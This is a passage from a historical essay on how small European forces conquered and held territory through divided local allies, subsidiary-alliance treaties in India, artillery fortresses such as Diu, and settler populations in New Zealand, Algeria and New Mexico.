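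Now suppose the empire has gone, *m* has halved to 4, and reinforcements have doubled the invader's own troops to 10, so his strength is still 40. The three allies together have 90 and could expel him, but if one stays loyal, the invader's side has 70 against 60 and wins. He charges each ally 10 in tribute, but only 4 if that ally stays loyal while the other two rebel. He takes 20 from any ally who rebels and loses. If a rebellion succeeds, each ally loses 8 in the war.

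| Number of allies who rebel | Cost to each rebel | Cost to each loyal ally |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| One | 20 | 10 |
| Two | 20 | 4 |
| Three | 8 | – |

All three allies would be better off rebelling together than paying tribute. But each does better by staying loyal, whatever the other two do, so nobody rebels and the invader never has to pay the reward. If he offered a smaller reward, cutting the tribute only to 9, an ally who was sure the other two would rebel would join them.

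The invader still relies on part of his edge. If *m* fell to 1, he and one loyal ally would have 40 against two rebels' 60, and he would lose. If he could also recruit 30 from the defeated empire, he would have 70 and win. Recruiting former enemies can make up for a fading edge. The example assumes that the allies cannot make a binding agreement with one another, since they would be free of him if they could.

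### The subsidiary alliance

The East India Company used treaties to stop its allies from making such agreements. Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler paid for Company troops and gave up an independent foreign policy. Ali Khan, the Nizam (ruler) of Hyderabad in southern India, had reason to want protection because the Marathas had beaten him in 1795 while the Company, his supposed friend, stayed out. In September 1798 he signed a treaty with Richard Wellesley, the Company's governor-general.

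The 1798 treaty gave the Nizam of Hyderabad six battalions of East India Company sepoys, around 6,000 men, stationed permanently in his territory. He was to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for them in regular instalments. If he quarrelled with the Marathas, the Company would mediate. He also had to dismiss his French officers and break up their corps of some 14,000 men. Company troops surrounded the corps that October and disarmed it.

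A second treaty, in 1800, forbade him to negotiate with other states without consulting the Company and required him to accept its judgement in disputes with them. In return, the Company promised to defend him against all attackers and not to interfere between him and his subjects. The treaty also enlarged the force and replaced his cash payments with land. He handed over the districts he had gained from Mysore in two wars he had fought as the Company's ally.

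Together, the terms left the ruler unable to resist the Company, though each one looked like protection. The troops who guarded him took orders from the Company, he had lost the best part of his own army, and he could not openly seek help from another ruler. In the model, the Company had raised its local strength, *H*, at his expense and removed him from the opposing strength, *D*.

The Company treated Awadh, in northern India, more harshly. Earlier nawabs had run up large arrears for the Company troops stationed there, and a treaty of 1798 set the annual charge at 7.6 million rupees. Wellesley then sent more troops than the new nawab, Saadat Ali Khan, wanted, which raised the bill to about 13 million. He argued that the nawab would soon be unable to pay, and demanded land instead. In November 1801 Saadat Ali Khan gave up roughly half his territory, valued at about 13.5 million rupees a year.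 He also had to disband most of his army and govern the rest of his territory on the Company's advice. Arrears were useful to the Company because it could exchange a debt that might go unpaid for a tax base it controlled.

Other rulers could see what had happened to Hyderabad and Awadh, but an immediate enemy could still frighten them into signing subsidiary alliances. In October 1802 a rival Maratha army drove the Peshwa out of his capital, and by the end of the year he had accepted one to get the capital back.

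### Weapons or allies?

Historians disagree about how much of European expansion such alliances explain. Geoffrey Parker, who co-wrote the study of Asian firearms, stresses a military revolution that produced drilled infantry, artillery fortresses and ships with heavy guns. Hoffman traces such advances to the wars among Europe's rulers, which he likens to a tournament in which each competitor spends heavily for a small chance of a great prize. In the 1780s, military spending exceeded 7 per cent of national income in France and 12 per cent in Britain. Frequent war was not enough by itself to produce these advances. Eighteenth-century India also had frequent wars and adopted new weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from the West.

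Hoffman also says that European rulers fought for glory. Turchin, in a review also called *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, doubts that this was peculiar to them. He proposes instead that constant war eliminated the states that were bad at it. Europe had more than 500 independent states in 1450 and around 30 in 1914.

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans succeeded overseas by winning local support, and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western states, rather than through military superiority. The features of Europe's supposed military revolution, he argues, were missing from its overseas expeditions. A review of his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak* in Asian Review of Books gives some of the evidence. Small, semi-private bands carried out most of the expansion, and outside the Americas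 they often held only a few ports, which local rulers allowed them to keep. Portugal and the Habsburgs did commit large armies and large sums of money in North Africa, but they failed there.

Parker's account fits the Portuguese victories at sea better than the conquest of Peru, where a few dozen horsemen with swords and lances did more than firearms. It is also a poor fit for late eighteenth-century India, where rulers hired European officers and bought European guns but still lost to the East India Company.

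Hoffman has a good reply to those who credit the allies with the victory. He argues that Tlaxcala and its neighbours, who had hated the Aztecs for decades but could not defeat them, joined Cortés because his men could break the Aztec line for them to exploit. Tlaxcala's decision to make terms with the Spaniards after three battles supports him. His argument is less useful for explaining why Tlaxcala took the Spaniards in during the summer of 1520, after the allies had seen them flee Tenochtitlan. Hoffman also defines gunpowder technology to include swords, training, supply, administration and anything else that made victory more likely, so almost any victory would count as evidence for his argument.

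Sharman explains that weak Europeans survived beside strong Asian states by deferring to them, but this does not explain the conquests of Mexico and Bengal. Divided enemies were common everywhere, including in Europe, so his account also needs to explain why local factions sided with these particular strangers. One reason is that a modest military edge convinced the first allies that the newcomers were worth backing, and the numbers those allies added convinced others to join. After the main enemy fell, the allies' distrust of one another did more than Spanish weapons to keep them obedient.

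### The rising of 1857

The Company's most important local supporters were its own sepoys, and in 1857 most of its Bengal army turned against it. Many of these men came from the same high-caste farming families in Awadh and Bihar. They shared barracks and grievances, so they could trust one another in a way that Tlaxcala and Chalco could not. The Company had annexed the rest of Awadh in 1856 despite its treaties, and soldiers believed that it had greased new rifle cartridges with cow and pig fat. Only about a dozen of the Bengal army's 74 regular infantry regiments came through intact; the rest mutinied or were disarmed or disbanded. When the rising began, there were about 40,000 British soldiers in India and well over 200,000 Indian ones.

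But the trust did not extend much further than the Bengal army and the districts around it. The Company's Madras and Bombay armies recruited from other regions and mostly stayed loyal. The Sikhs of Punjab had lost their kingdom to the Company only eight years earlier, but Bengal sepoys had helped conquer it, and Mughal emperors had executed two of the Sikhs' religious leaders. The Sikhs did not want sepoys to restore a Mughal emperor, and thousands enlisted with the British. Nepal sent Gurkha troops. In Hyderabad the Nizam's government kept its alliance and helped defeat an attack on the British residency. The rebels themselves were fighting for different rulers. Those in Delhi backed the Mughal emperor, the adopted son of the last Peshwa led the rising at Kanpur, and the sepoys in Lucknow crowned a young son of Awadh's deposed king.

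Britain also sent tens of thousands of soldiers by sea, and its troops had the new Enfield rifle, while many mutineers fought with older muskets. These advantages explain part of the British victory. But the British retook Delhi in September 1857, before most of the reinforcements had arrived, and more than half of the force that retook it was Indian or Gurkha. The rifles would probably not have been enough without those men.

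Afterwards the British rewarded those who had supported them. The governor-general, Charles Canning, promised loyal princes that their adopted heirs could succeed them. This ended the practice of refusing to recognize such heirs, which the Company had used to annex several states. Recruiters turned from Awadh to Punjab and Nepal. The army aimed to keep at least one British soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, and it assigned nearly all the artillery to British troops.

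## What could fortresses hold, and what could they not?

An invader with few men and no reliable allies needed somewhere to hold out until help arrived. Albuquerque started building fortresses as soon as he had won. At Melaka in 1511, his men worked day and night and finished a timber castle within a month. They then pulled down houses and mosques for stone to build a permanent one. An Italian who was with them reported that Albuquerque had done much the same at Goa the year before.

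Subrahmanyam and Parker argue that the artillery fortress was the only European military innovation that "proved a universal asset". Heavy naval guns played little part in Mexico and Peru, and firearms were already familiar in Asia, but newcomers almost anywhere could use a fortress to consolidate and defend what they had taken.

### How an artillery fortress works

Medieval builders in Europe made castle walls tall because attackers usually tried to climb them. With limited stone, a tall wall also had to be thin, and cannon could knock it down. Devereaux, in *Collections*, a history of fortification, gives the example of Mordano in northern Italy, which might have delayed an army for weeks. Charles VIII of France arrived with mobile siege guns on 19 October 1494, and by the next day he had broken through the wall and sacked Mordano.

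Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls of earth faced with stone or brick. Packed earth absorbs the force of a cannonball instead of shattering. The engineers sloped the wall backwards so that shots struck it at an angle, and dug a wide ditch in front to shield its base.

A low, sloping wall is easier to climb than a tall one, so the defenders had to shoot attackers before they got to the top. But a man on a straight wall couldn't fire at somebody directly below without leaning out, so engineers built bastions, arrow-shaped platforms that jutted out from the corners of the fort. Defenders could fire along the foot of the main wall from a bastion's sides and aim heavier guns at the enemy's batteries from its outer faces. If the angles were right, each bastion also covered the ground in front of its neighbours, and attackers had nowhere to shelter.

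Such a fort could still fall. Attackers dug trenches towards it, mostly at night, and moved their guns forward to batter the wall at close range. Devereaux writes that both sides could estimate how fast the digging would go, how long each side's supplies would last and when a relieving army might arrive. Suppose the besiegers need 120 days to make a breach and the garrison has food for 150. If relief can come in 90 days, the garrison only has to hold out until then. If bad weather delays the relief until day 130, the fort falls ten days before it arrives. But if the besiegers run out of food or money on day 100, they have to leave even if no relieving army has come.

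### Why forts needed ships

Europeans in Asia usually built their forts on a coast or at a river mouth, where ships could bring men, food and gunpowder. An army could surround such a fort on land, but it needed a strong fleet to cut off the garrison. The sultan of Mataram, the main power on Java, brought 10,000 men against the Dutch at Batavia, now Jakarta, in 1628 and at least twice as many in 1629. The town had only provisional defences, but in the second year Dutch ships destroyed rice the sultan had stored along the coast for his army, and his hungry troops gave up the siege.

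Ships needed forts just as much. Wooden hulls rotted, crews fell ill, and a fleet waiting out the monsoon needed a harbour where no local ruler could refuse it water or timber. Ships could also use a fort as a base for controlling a strait. According to *Fortresses*, a chapter on how the Dutch East India Company fought, this was one reason the Dutch spent so much on taking Melaka. They already had Batavia, so Melaka would give them control of both western approaches to the South China Sea.

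Subrahmanyam and Parker find that the geometrical fortresses Europeans built on the South Asian mainland usually withstood local attack. They add that fortifications in the old vertical style, including Melaka's castle, were adequate against most local rulers. The Portuguese and Spaniards began to modernise their cheaper, straight-walled forts mainly when Dutch and English ships arrived, each carrying dozens of cannon.

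Indian fortresses could be just as hard to take. In 1687 the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb brought about 100 siege guns and 100,000 men against Golconda, in southern India. The guns never got close enough to do much damage. He had three mines dug under the walls, but two blew back on his own men and the third failed to ignite. Golconda fell after eight months, when a disaffected nobleman opened a gate.

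Angled bastions therefore can't be the whole reason Europeans kept their ports. Thick walls of several designs could delay an army, but the Europeans could also send help by sea in the meantime. The Portuguese forts would be a good test of how much the new design added, but Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire* notes that English-language scholars have largely neglected them.

### The Portuguese chain and its customs houses

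Goa, on India's west coast, became Portugal's main base in Asia. Portugal also held Melaka, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, and from 1515 it held Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. But Portugal had failed to take Aden in 1513, so merchants could still carry spices up the Red Sea to Egypt.

The Portuguese also wanted Diu, an island port in Gujarat, and eventually got it by bargaining. Casillas Pérez (2023), in *Ecos del océano Índico*, describes how Sultan Bahadur of Gujarat, who was losing a war against the Mughals, asked the Portuguese for help in 1535. In return he gave them control of Diu's customs house and permission to build a fort. By the middle of 1536 he had recovered most of his territory and regretted the bargain, so he sent an envoy to Constantinople to look for a stronger ally. The Portuguese found out. In February 1537 Bahadur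 died in a fight that broke out after he visited the Portuguese governor's ship. He had needed Portuguese help for about a year, but they now had a fort in Diu. Sharman's point that Europeans often held ports with a local ruler's permission fits how this fort began, but not its later history.

Taxes on trade could pay for a fort's garrison. The Portuguese required Asian merchant ships to carry a *cartaz*, a pass issued at their forts. It named the ship and its destination, and usually obliged the captain to call at a Portuguese port and pay duty on his cargo. The pass was cheap, so most of the money came from the duty. Portuguese patrols could seize a ship that had no pass or had broken its terms.

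To see why a merchant might pay, suppose the duty is 5 per cent of his cargo's value and patrols catch one evader in ten and take the whole cargo. Evading the duty then costs him 10 per cent on average, so paying is cheaper. If patrols catch only one in fifty, evasion costs 2 per cent and he does better to take the risk. The customs house therefore depended on the patrols, and the patrols depended on the harbour beside it. The patrols never caught everyone. Subrahmanyam and Parker mention that the Mappila Muslims of Kerala went on trading with Gujarat and the Red Sea despite every Portuguese attempt to stop them.

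### The two sieges of Diu

Bahadur's appeal to the Ottomans produced a fleet, but only after his death. Suez had little timber, so the governor of Egypt, Hadım Süleyman Pasha, had shipbuilding materials brought by sea to Egypt and carried overland from Cairo. He was also short of sailors and forced captured Venetians to serve. sheikhdrsultan.ae's *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* puts the fleet at 64 vessels carrying about 6,500 men, while Military Wiki gives 72 ships and 130 cannon.

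A Gujarati army began the siege of Diu on 26 June 1538 against a garrison of 600 under António da Silveira. He had already warned Goa that an Ottoman fleet might come. When it arrived on 4 September and closed the harbour, he sent a small boat through the blockade with a call for help, according to *Siege of Diu (1538)*, an online encyclopedia article. Unlike the Gujaratis, the Ottomans could attack from the sea as well as the land. But Ottoman soldiers had plundered the city, and some Gujarati commanders withdrew in resentment. The Ottoman commander, Süleyman, then heard that a strong Portuguese fleet was coming, and he left on 6 November. By then only about forty defenders could still fight.

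Khwaja Safar, lord of Surat, planned the siege of 1546. Eleven years earlier, he had advised Bahadur to ask the Portuguese for help. *O Segundo Cerco de Diu (1546)* (Jesus, 2012) describes his careful preparations. He hired five engineers from Constantinople and veterans from abroad, including men who had been at the Ottoman siege of Rhodes in 1522. He started in April so that the monsoon would close the sea before Goa could send much help. Between 30,000 and 40,000 labourers built a wall about 200 metres from the fort and a maze of covered lanes leading towards it. Even so, the besiegers took two months to reach the ditch.

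A stray cannon shot killed Safar on 24 June. His mercenaries began to leave, until his son took over the command and the money to pay them. Most of the besiegers' food came by sea. The fort's captain, João de Mascarenhas, sent men to capture the supply boats, and the price of rice in the besiegers' camp rose sharply. Portuguese agents also poisoned wells and springs there, killing many people.

The governor of Portuguese India, João de Castro, managed to send one of his sons with reinforcements in May and another in August. He arrived himself in November and broke the siege in a battle on the 10th.

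| | 1538 | 1546 |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison at the start | 600 | 210 |
| Besiegers | About 6,500 Ottomans, plus a Gujarati army | 10,000–20,000 soldiers, with 3,000–6,000 at the front |
| Length | 19 weeks, the last nine with the Ottoman fleet present | About 29 weeks |
| Relief | The Ottomans left on news of a Portuguese fleet | Reinforcements in May and August, the governor's army in November |
| Attackers per defender | 11, counting only the Ottomans | 48–95 in all, 14–29 at the front |

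The ratios are rough because chroniclers exaggerated enemy numbers, as Jesus warns, and the 1546 figures leave out the reinforcements that reached the garrison during the siege. The ratio at the front better reflects what the defenders faced, since most of the besieging army was in the city, resting or in reserve. In the inequality *m* × *H* > *D*, a garrison of 210 would need a multiplier between 14 and 29 to match the besiegers at the front. Guns alone could hardly explain a multiplier that large, because the besiegers had heavy guns too. Most of it had to come from the walls, while relief kept *H* from falling to zero.

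Gujarat's rulers could also have won by attacking several forts at once, since the Portuguese at Goa could not have relieved them all. The sultan asked other Indian rulers to join him, but they knew the Portuguese might retaliate if the plan failed, so they waited to see who won at Diu. Spain's allies in Mexico had been in a similar position, where each did better by staying loyal. Gujarat never tried to retake the fort at Diu again.

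### Castles in England after 1066

William of Normandy faced a different problem when he conquered England, where perhaps 10,000 Normans and other newcomers had to control some two million people, most of them farmers spread across the countryside. William and his followers built castles, usually an earth mound with a wooden tower on top and a fenced yard below. Forced English labourers could finish a simple one in weeks. In towns, the builders cleared whatever was in the way, including 166 houses in Lincoln.

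Historians often estimate that the Normans had built at least 500 castles by 1100, an average of one for every 260 square kilometres of England. If the castles had been evenly spaced, few villages would have been more than about ten kilometres from one. They were denser along the Welsh border than elsewhere, but horsemen from a castle could still reach many of the surrounding villages and return the same day. The lord could collect rents, punish resistance and store food where rebels could not easily get it.

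Norman castles fell when enough enemies attacked them together. In September 1069 English rebels and a Danish fleet captured the two castles at York and killed most of the men inside. William marched north with his army, retook the city and paid the Danes to leave. That winter his troops burned crops and villages across the region, and tens of thousands of people may have starved. The castles let small garrisons control the country between rebellions, but William needed his army to put down a large rebellion.

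The Portuguese could not have copied this system across India. They had too few men to garrison hundreds of inland forts, which ships couldn't relieve. Customs duties could also fund a Portuguese fort without any control of farmland, whereas a Norman castle drew its income from the land around it. The Portuguese did rule villages and tax their land around Goa and Bassein, a port south of Diu, but they never extended that rule far into India.

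### How the forts fell

Shah Abbas of Persia wanted to recover the island of Hormuz from the Portuguese but had no navy. In 1622 the English East India Company, which wanted trading privileges in Persia, lent him its ships. The Persians and English first took a fort on nearby Qeshm, which supplied Hormuz with much of its water. English ships then carried Persian soldiers to Hormuz and kept the Portuguese fleet from helping the defenders, while the Persians dug mines under the walls. Hormuz surrendered after about ten weeks.

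Hughli, a Portuguese trading settlement far up a river in Bengal, had no proper fortress. The Mughal emperor Shah Jahan had several complaints against it, including the slave trade run by Portuguese raiders in the region. In 1632 his governor besieged it for about three months and blocked the river so that the inhabitants could not easily escape. Goa, on the other side of India, could do little to help. Subrahmanyam and Parker count Hughli as a Mughal triumph, but it is poor evidence about artillery fortresses, since the Mughals did not have to take one.

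At Portuguese Melaka, the Dutch had the ships, and their ally Johor, a Malay sultanate, supplied soldiers and labour. From 1636 the Dutch blockaded Goa during the sailing season, which made it hard for the Portuguese to send relief. The formal siege of Melaka began in the summer of 1640. Hunger and disease killed many defenders, though the besiegers also suffered badly from disease. The Dutch stormed the city in January 1641.

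The fall of Fort Zeelandia on Taiwan shows that an Asian army could capture a European fort without European ships. Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander fighting the Qing dynasty, needed a new base and landed in April 1661 with 25,000 men and a large fleet. About 900 Dutch soldiers held the fort. Zheng's first bombardment and assault failed, so he set out to starve them out. The Dutch in Batavia sent a relief fleet, but storms delayed it, and its attack on Zheng's forces failed. The Dutch had only a small outlying fort to protect the hill that overlooked Fort Zeelandia. A deserter advised Zheng to take the outlying fort, and Zheng's gunners destroyed it in January 1662. They could then fire straight into the main fort, which surrendered a week later, after nine months of siege.

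According to *Fortresses*, the Dutch East India Company lost only one other fort to non-Europeans in its history. This was Rembang, on Java, in 1741, where the commander had lost his mind and his troops were mutinying. The count seems too low, because the kingdom of Kandy captured the Dutch fort at Matara, in Ceylon, in 1761, though the Dutch recovered it the following year. Either way, few Asian rulers tried to take such forts, partly because their revenue came from farmland, which the forts did not threaten.

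Asian rulers could also build similar fortresses. Portuguese residents helped the sultan of Makassar, in eastern Indonesia, to fortify his capital, and by the 1660s a wall ran along the seafront for about eleven kilometres. The Dutch attacked in 1667 with warships and local allies. Subrahmanyam and Parker write that the seafront forts fell one by one, while *Fortresses* says the fleet used up its ammunition without result. Both say the Dutch defeated Makassar only two years later, with a mine under the walls of the main fort. The Dutch could take such a fortress because they had ships to isolate it, allies to do much of the fighting and men who knew how to dig mines.

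A fort could also outlast the trade that had paid for it. Diu became a minor place as Surat grew into Gujarat's leading port and the Dutch and English took more of the trade, but Portugal kept it for 426 years in all. On 18 December 1961 India attacked by land, sea and air. Portugal could not send relief, and Diu surrendered the next day.

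## When did settlers make a conquest permanent?

A colony of farmers was harder to dislodge than a fort such as Diu, which could not hold out for long without help by sea. The colonists grew their own food, paid taxes locally and could serve as militia without waiting for a ship. Their children replaced the people they lost. A soldier went home when his posting ended, but a family that had spent twenty years clearing a farm had good reason to fight for it. To remove the settlers, opponents had to defeat or drive out whole districts.

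Settlers also made new enemies. Rulers who tolerated a trading post because it took little from them had no such reason to tolerate people who wanted their land. A young colony could therefore be in more danger than a trading post, and its survival depended heavily on how fast it grew.

### New Zealand's census figures

About 2,050 Europeans lived in New Zealand at the start of 1840, according to *Population, Population Trends, and the Census* (2009) in Te Ara, the country's online encyclopedia. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, put the Māori population that year at 70,000 to 90,000, or about forty Māori to each European. That February the first Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. NZHistory's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* suggests that the Māori majority may have made many chiefs more willing to sign, since so few settlers would not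 have seemed much of a threat.

The later figures in the table come from the censuses in Te Ara's *Population* (2009), except the Māori count for 1858, which that article misprints.

| Year | Europeans | Māori | Europeans per 100 Māori | European growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2,050 | 70,000–90,000 | 2–3 | – |
| 1858 | 59,413 | 56,049 | 106 | 19% |
| 1874 | 297,654 | 47,330 | 629 | 11% |
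| 1901 | 770,304 | 45,549 | 1,691 | 3.6% |

The Māori figures are rougher than the European ones. Chapple explains in *From Missionary Counts to the First Official Māori Census of 1858* that missionaries had earlier estimated the population by multiplying the number of fighting men by three. The count of 1857–58 took a year and used some returns from 1855. Later in the century, some Māori were wary of census-takers because they feared the government wanted to know how well they could resist it. But the European population was growing by about 10,000 a year by then, so even if the Māori count was wrong by several thousand, the date when the two populations were equal would move by only a year or so.

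Between the start of 1840 and the end of 1858 the European population grew 29-fold. It grew by about 19 per cent a year on average, so it doubled in just under four years.

Births contributed little to this. The excess of births over deaths peaked at 2.9 per cent a year in the late 1870s. Even at that rate, the 2,050 Europeans of 1840 would have grown to only about 3,550 by the end of 1858, and would not have reached the 1858 Māori total until the 1950s. Almost all the other Europeans were immigrants. The New Zealand Company, a private colonising firm, brought about 12,000 settlers in the 1840s. The discovery of gold in 1861 brought many more, and in 1874 the government assisted 32,118 immigrants. Immigration almost stopped during the depression of the late 1880s, but by then there were more than half a million Europeans, and the colony could grow without new arrivals.

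### The wars of the 1860s and the transfer of land

Pool and Kukutai write that 65 per cent of New Zealand's land had passed out of Māori ownership by 1860. Much of that land was in the South Island, where few Māori lived. War broke out in the North Island, where tribes still controlled most of the land outside the coastal towns.

The fighting began in Taranaki, in the west of the North Island, over a disputed land purchase. Te Ara puts the first British force there at 1,200 regular soldiers and 500 or 600 settler militia and volunteers. Reinforcements raised the total above 3,000, and the Māori never had half as many men in the field at once. In July 1863 the governor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato district, south of Auckland. Te Ara's *Empire and Commonwealth* says imperial troops peaked at 18,000 in 1864, or about one for every nine or ten Europeans in the colony, though the figure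 may include colonial units. By the missionaries' rule of one fighting man for every three people, the whole Māori population of 1858 could have supplied fewer than 19,000, and many tribes stayed neutral or sided with the Crown. Even so, *Remoter Australasia 1861–1890* (2013), a chapter in a history of New Zealand, calls the Waikato campaign a narrow victory won by numbers. It credits the historian James Belich with showing that Māori resistance worked until numbers overwhelmed it.

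At this stage the settlers could not have won without the British army, but they were supposed to pay £40 a year towards each infantryman, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *British Troops in New Zealand* (1966). For the 10,000 or so imperial troops in the colony at the end of 1865, that would have come to at least £400,000, or about £2 for every European in the colony. The colonial government was also quarrelling with London over the confiscation of Māori land, and late in 1864 it decided to rely on its own forces and Māori auxiliaries. London agreed, because it thought the growing colony should be able to defend itself. The last regiment left in February 1870, and many settlers were furious.

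New Zealand's settlers had reason to worry, because in 1868 Titokowaru, a Māori leader in southern Taranaki, had shattered the colony's main field force. Many of the men who escaped mutinied or went home. Titokowaru won back much of the district, then lost it when his followers deserted him, apparently over an affair with another chief's wife. The settlers were lucky, but with more than 200,000 people they could also recruit another force, and Titokowaru had no comparable reserve. The fighting ended in 1872.

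The New Zealand government recruited some of its soldiers as military settlers, who served in return for farms on confiscated land. The New Zealand Gazette's *Census Statistics Table* of 1865 lists 6,382 people under the military settlers and the Colonial Defence Force combined, including 1,243 women and girls.

The New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863 allowed the government to take land from any tribe it judged to be in rebellion. The government confiscated 1.3 million hectares, according to Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land*. This was only about 5 per cent of the country, though it included most of the lower Waikato. Purchase and law transferred far more land. The Native Land Court, set up under Acts of 1862 and 1865, turned land that a whole tribe used into property with named owners, at first no more than ten for a block of any size. These owners could sell the land, and everyone else lost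 their claim. Māori landholdings halved between 1860 and 1891 and had fallen to about 8 per cent of the country by 1920.

Settlers elected the parliament that passed these laws, so as their numbers grew, they gained more soldiers and more power over land. The land in turn made room for more settlers. By 1961 the Māori population had recovered to about 167,000, more than three times its size in 1901, but New Zealand by then had 2.2 million Europeans.

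### A million settlers leave Algeria

France invaded Algeria in 1830. By the 1950s about a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. The Europeans ran the cities and owned much of the best farmland, and a 1947 law gave them and a small number of Muslims half the seats in an Algerian assembly. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence in 1954, and France eventually kept more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria.

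By 1960 support for the war had all but vanished in mainland France, according to Refugee History's *Victims of decolonisation*. The Évian Accords of March 1962 brought a ceasefire and opened the way to independence. Mainland voters approved them by a large majority in an April referendum, but nobody in Algeria could vote. The Organisation armée secrète (OAS), an armed group that wanted Algeria to stay French, tried to wreck the ceasefire. The OAS set off an average of 120 bombs a day in March, according to the reference series Country Studies.

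French officials had expected 400,000 people to leave Algeria over four years. Jordi's *1962* counts 800,000 departures between April and September. On 15 June one ship, the Cambodge, left Algiers carrying 1,233 passengers, though it had room for 437. The sources agree that the great majority left but differ on how many stayed. Jordi thinks another 120,000 stayed for two or three more years, Refugee History puts the number remaining at the end of that summer at about 150,000, and Country Studies says fewer than 30,000 chose to stay.

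Algeria's million Europeans were much easier to remove than one would expect from their numbers. A chapter in *Settler Economies in World History* (Lloyd, Metzer and Sutch, 2013) contrasts the settlers of Algeria, Kenya and Southern Rhodesia with those of New Zealand. The settlers in Africa never outnumbered the people around them, and they relied on the home country for the laws and money that secured their land and supplied them with cheap labour. So Algeria's Europeans lost most of their strength at once when France stopped fighting.

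The settlers' French citizenship had for years given them a claim on the French army, and in 1962 it also gave them the right to move to Marseille. Many left in fear for their lives. The OAS campaign had made that fear worse by destroying what trust remained between the communities. Most of the settlers were also not great landowners. Jordi puts their standard of living 15 to 20 per cent below that of people in mainland France.

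### New Mexico, 1680

The Spanish colony of New Mexico was over eighty years old in 1680, but it had only about 2,400 colonists, roughly as many as the Europeans in New Zealand in 1840. The colonists lived among perhaps 17,000 Pueblo people, who farmed in several dozen separate towns. Torrez, in *Pueblo Revolt of 1680*, blames that year's revolt on forced labour and the suppression of Pueblo religion. Pueblo people had risen several times before, beginning at Acoma in 1599, but the Spaniards had discovered and crushed each rising before it could spread.

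Popé, a Pueblo religious leader, coordinated the towns' revolt with knotted cords. According to UM System Pressbooks' *Literature of Native American Perspectives and Discovery*, he sent one to each town, and the leaders untied a knot every morning to count down to the revolt. The Spaniards captured two messengers and learned the date, so Popé brought the revolt forward by a day, to 10 August. Within three days the rebels had destroyed every Spanish settlement except Santa Fe, the capital, which they were besieging. They killed 400 people, and Wikipedia's *Pueblo Revolt* says the remaining 2,000 settlers left the province.

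The settlers retreated down the Rio Grande to El Paso, which Spain still held. Some gave up and moved away, but most of those who stayed regarded their property in New Mexico as a family inheritance, according to CNM's *The History of New Mexico*. When the new governor, Diego de Vargas, led an expedition back in 1692, he found Pueblo leaders who stood to gain from his support. At Pecos, the elders asked him to appoint their town's officials, which the National Park Service explains as an attempt to strengthen their own position. Some towns rebelled again in 1696, but this time the Spaniards kept the province.

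The Pueblos drove out the settlers without weakening the Spanish empire, and a Spanish governor returned twelve years later. The FLN did not drive France's army out of Algeria by force, but it made the war so costly and unpopular that France chose to leave and did not return to retake the country.

### Is there a threshold?

Settlers who became a large majority were rarely dislodged, but settlers did not need a majority to hold power. In 1965 the white government of Rhodesia declared independence from Britain. White people were about 5 per cent of the population, half the proportion of Europeans in Algeria, yet their government lasted until 1979. It already had its own parliament and army, and South Africa helped it. Algeria's Europeans had deputies in Paris but no army of their own, and they depended on decisions made in France.

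Such political rights depended partly on which country had founded the colony. In *Democratic Contradictions in European Settler Colonies*, Paine (2019) examined legislatures in 144 colonies from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. He found that settlers were organised well enough to demand elected institutions, but obtained them only where the colonising country had its own representative tradition, which in practice meant Britain.

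A national ratio can also hide large local differences. The political scientist Ian Lustick compared Algeria with Ireland to test whether settlement reaches a point of no return, according to the Middle East magazine MERIP (1995). He was asking this question about Israeli settlement in the West Bank and Gaza. In 1911, Protestants, many of them descended from British settlers, made up about a quarter of Ireland's population. Most of the island left the United Kingdom in 1922, but the six north-eastern counties, where Protestants were about two-thirds of the population, stayed in it.

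A more useful threshold is the point at which settlers can hold a territory without troops or money from home. In the model's terms, their own *H* must at least match *D*. New Zealand's settlers reached that point in about 1870, when they were a large majority. Rhodesia's settlers reached it for a time with a much smaller share of the population, because they had their own state and their opponents were divided. Algeria's settlers never reached it. The threshold can also move, since opponents may organise, find allies abroad or have more children than the settlers.

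### Crops, animals and weeds

The environmental historian Alfred Crosby asked why settlers multiplied in some places and not others. In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), he called temperate regions with large populations of European descent "Neo-Europes" and argued that Europeans took them over with the help of the species that came with them. Wheat gave them familiar food. Pigs, cattle and horses ran wild and bred faster than people could, so later arrivals found meat and transport already there. Grazing and ploughing broke up the native vegetation, and European grasses and weeds, which had lived with livestock for thousands of years, covered the bare soil and fed more livestock. Crosby also gave great weight to the diseases settlers brought.

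In the model, the animals and plants raised *H* by feeding more settlers on the same land. They also made the change harder to undo, because nobody could remove the clover. But useful species could also strengthen the settlers' opponents. Pool and Kukutai write that Māori quickly adopted pigs and potatoes, which protected them from malnutrition and so reduced infection. Chapple quotes an early visitor who watched chiefs muster their fighting men on the cleared ground after the potato harvest.

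Crosby's argument also fits Algeria, where the settlers' crops, livestock and diseases gave them little advantage over the Algerians. European wheat, vines and sheep did well there, but Algerians had grown wheat and kept sheep since antiquity, and had long lived with many of the same diseases.

### Where settlers could survive

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) proposed that death rates decided where Europeans settled. Where earlier arrivals had died in large numbers, few others followed, and colonial governments set up institutions to extract wealth. Where Europeans survived, they settled and wanted the property rights and courts they had known at home. These institutions outlasted colonial rule. The economists mainly wanted to explain present-day incomes, and in their 2000 working paper they attributed about three-quarters of the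 income differences among former colonies to institutions.

Rich countries can afford better institutions, so simply comparing incomes and institutions could not show which caused which. The economists therefore used the old death rates, assuming that deaths among soldiers and clergy centuries ago affect incomes today only through the institutions that followed.

Albouy (2012) challenged those death rates in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. In the working-paper version, he found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates taken from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of them on campaign, in a way that favoured the hypothesis. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that he had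 dropped more than half their sample, and that their result survived when they capped the most extreme rates.

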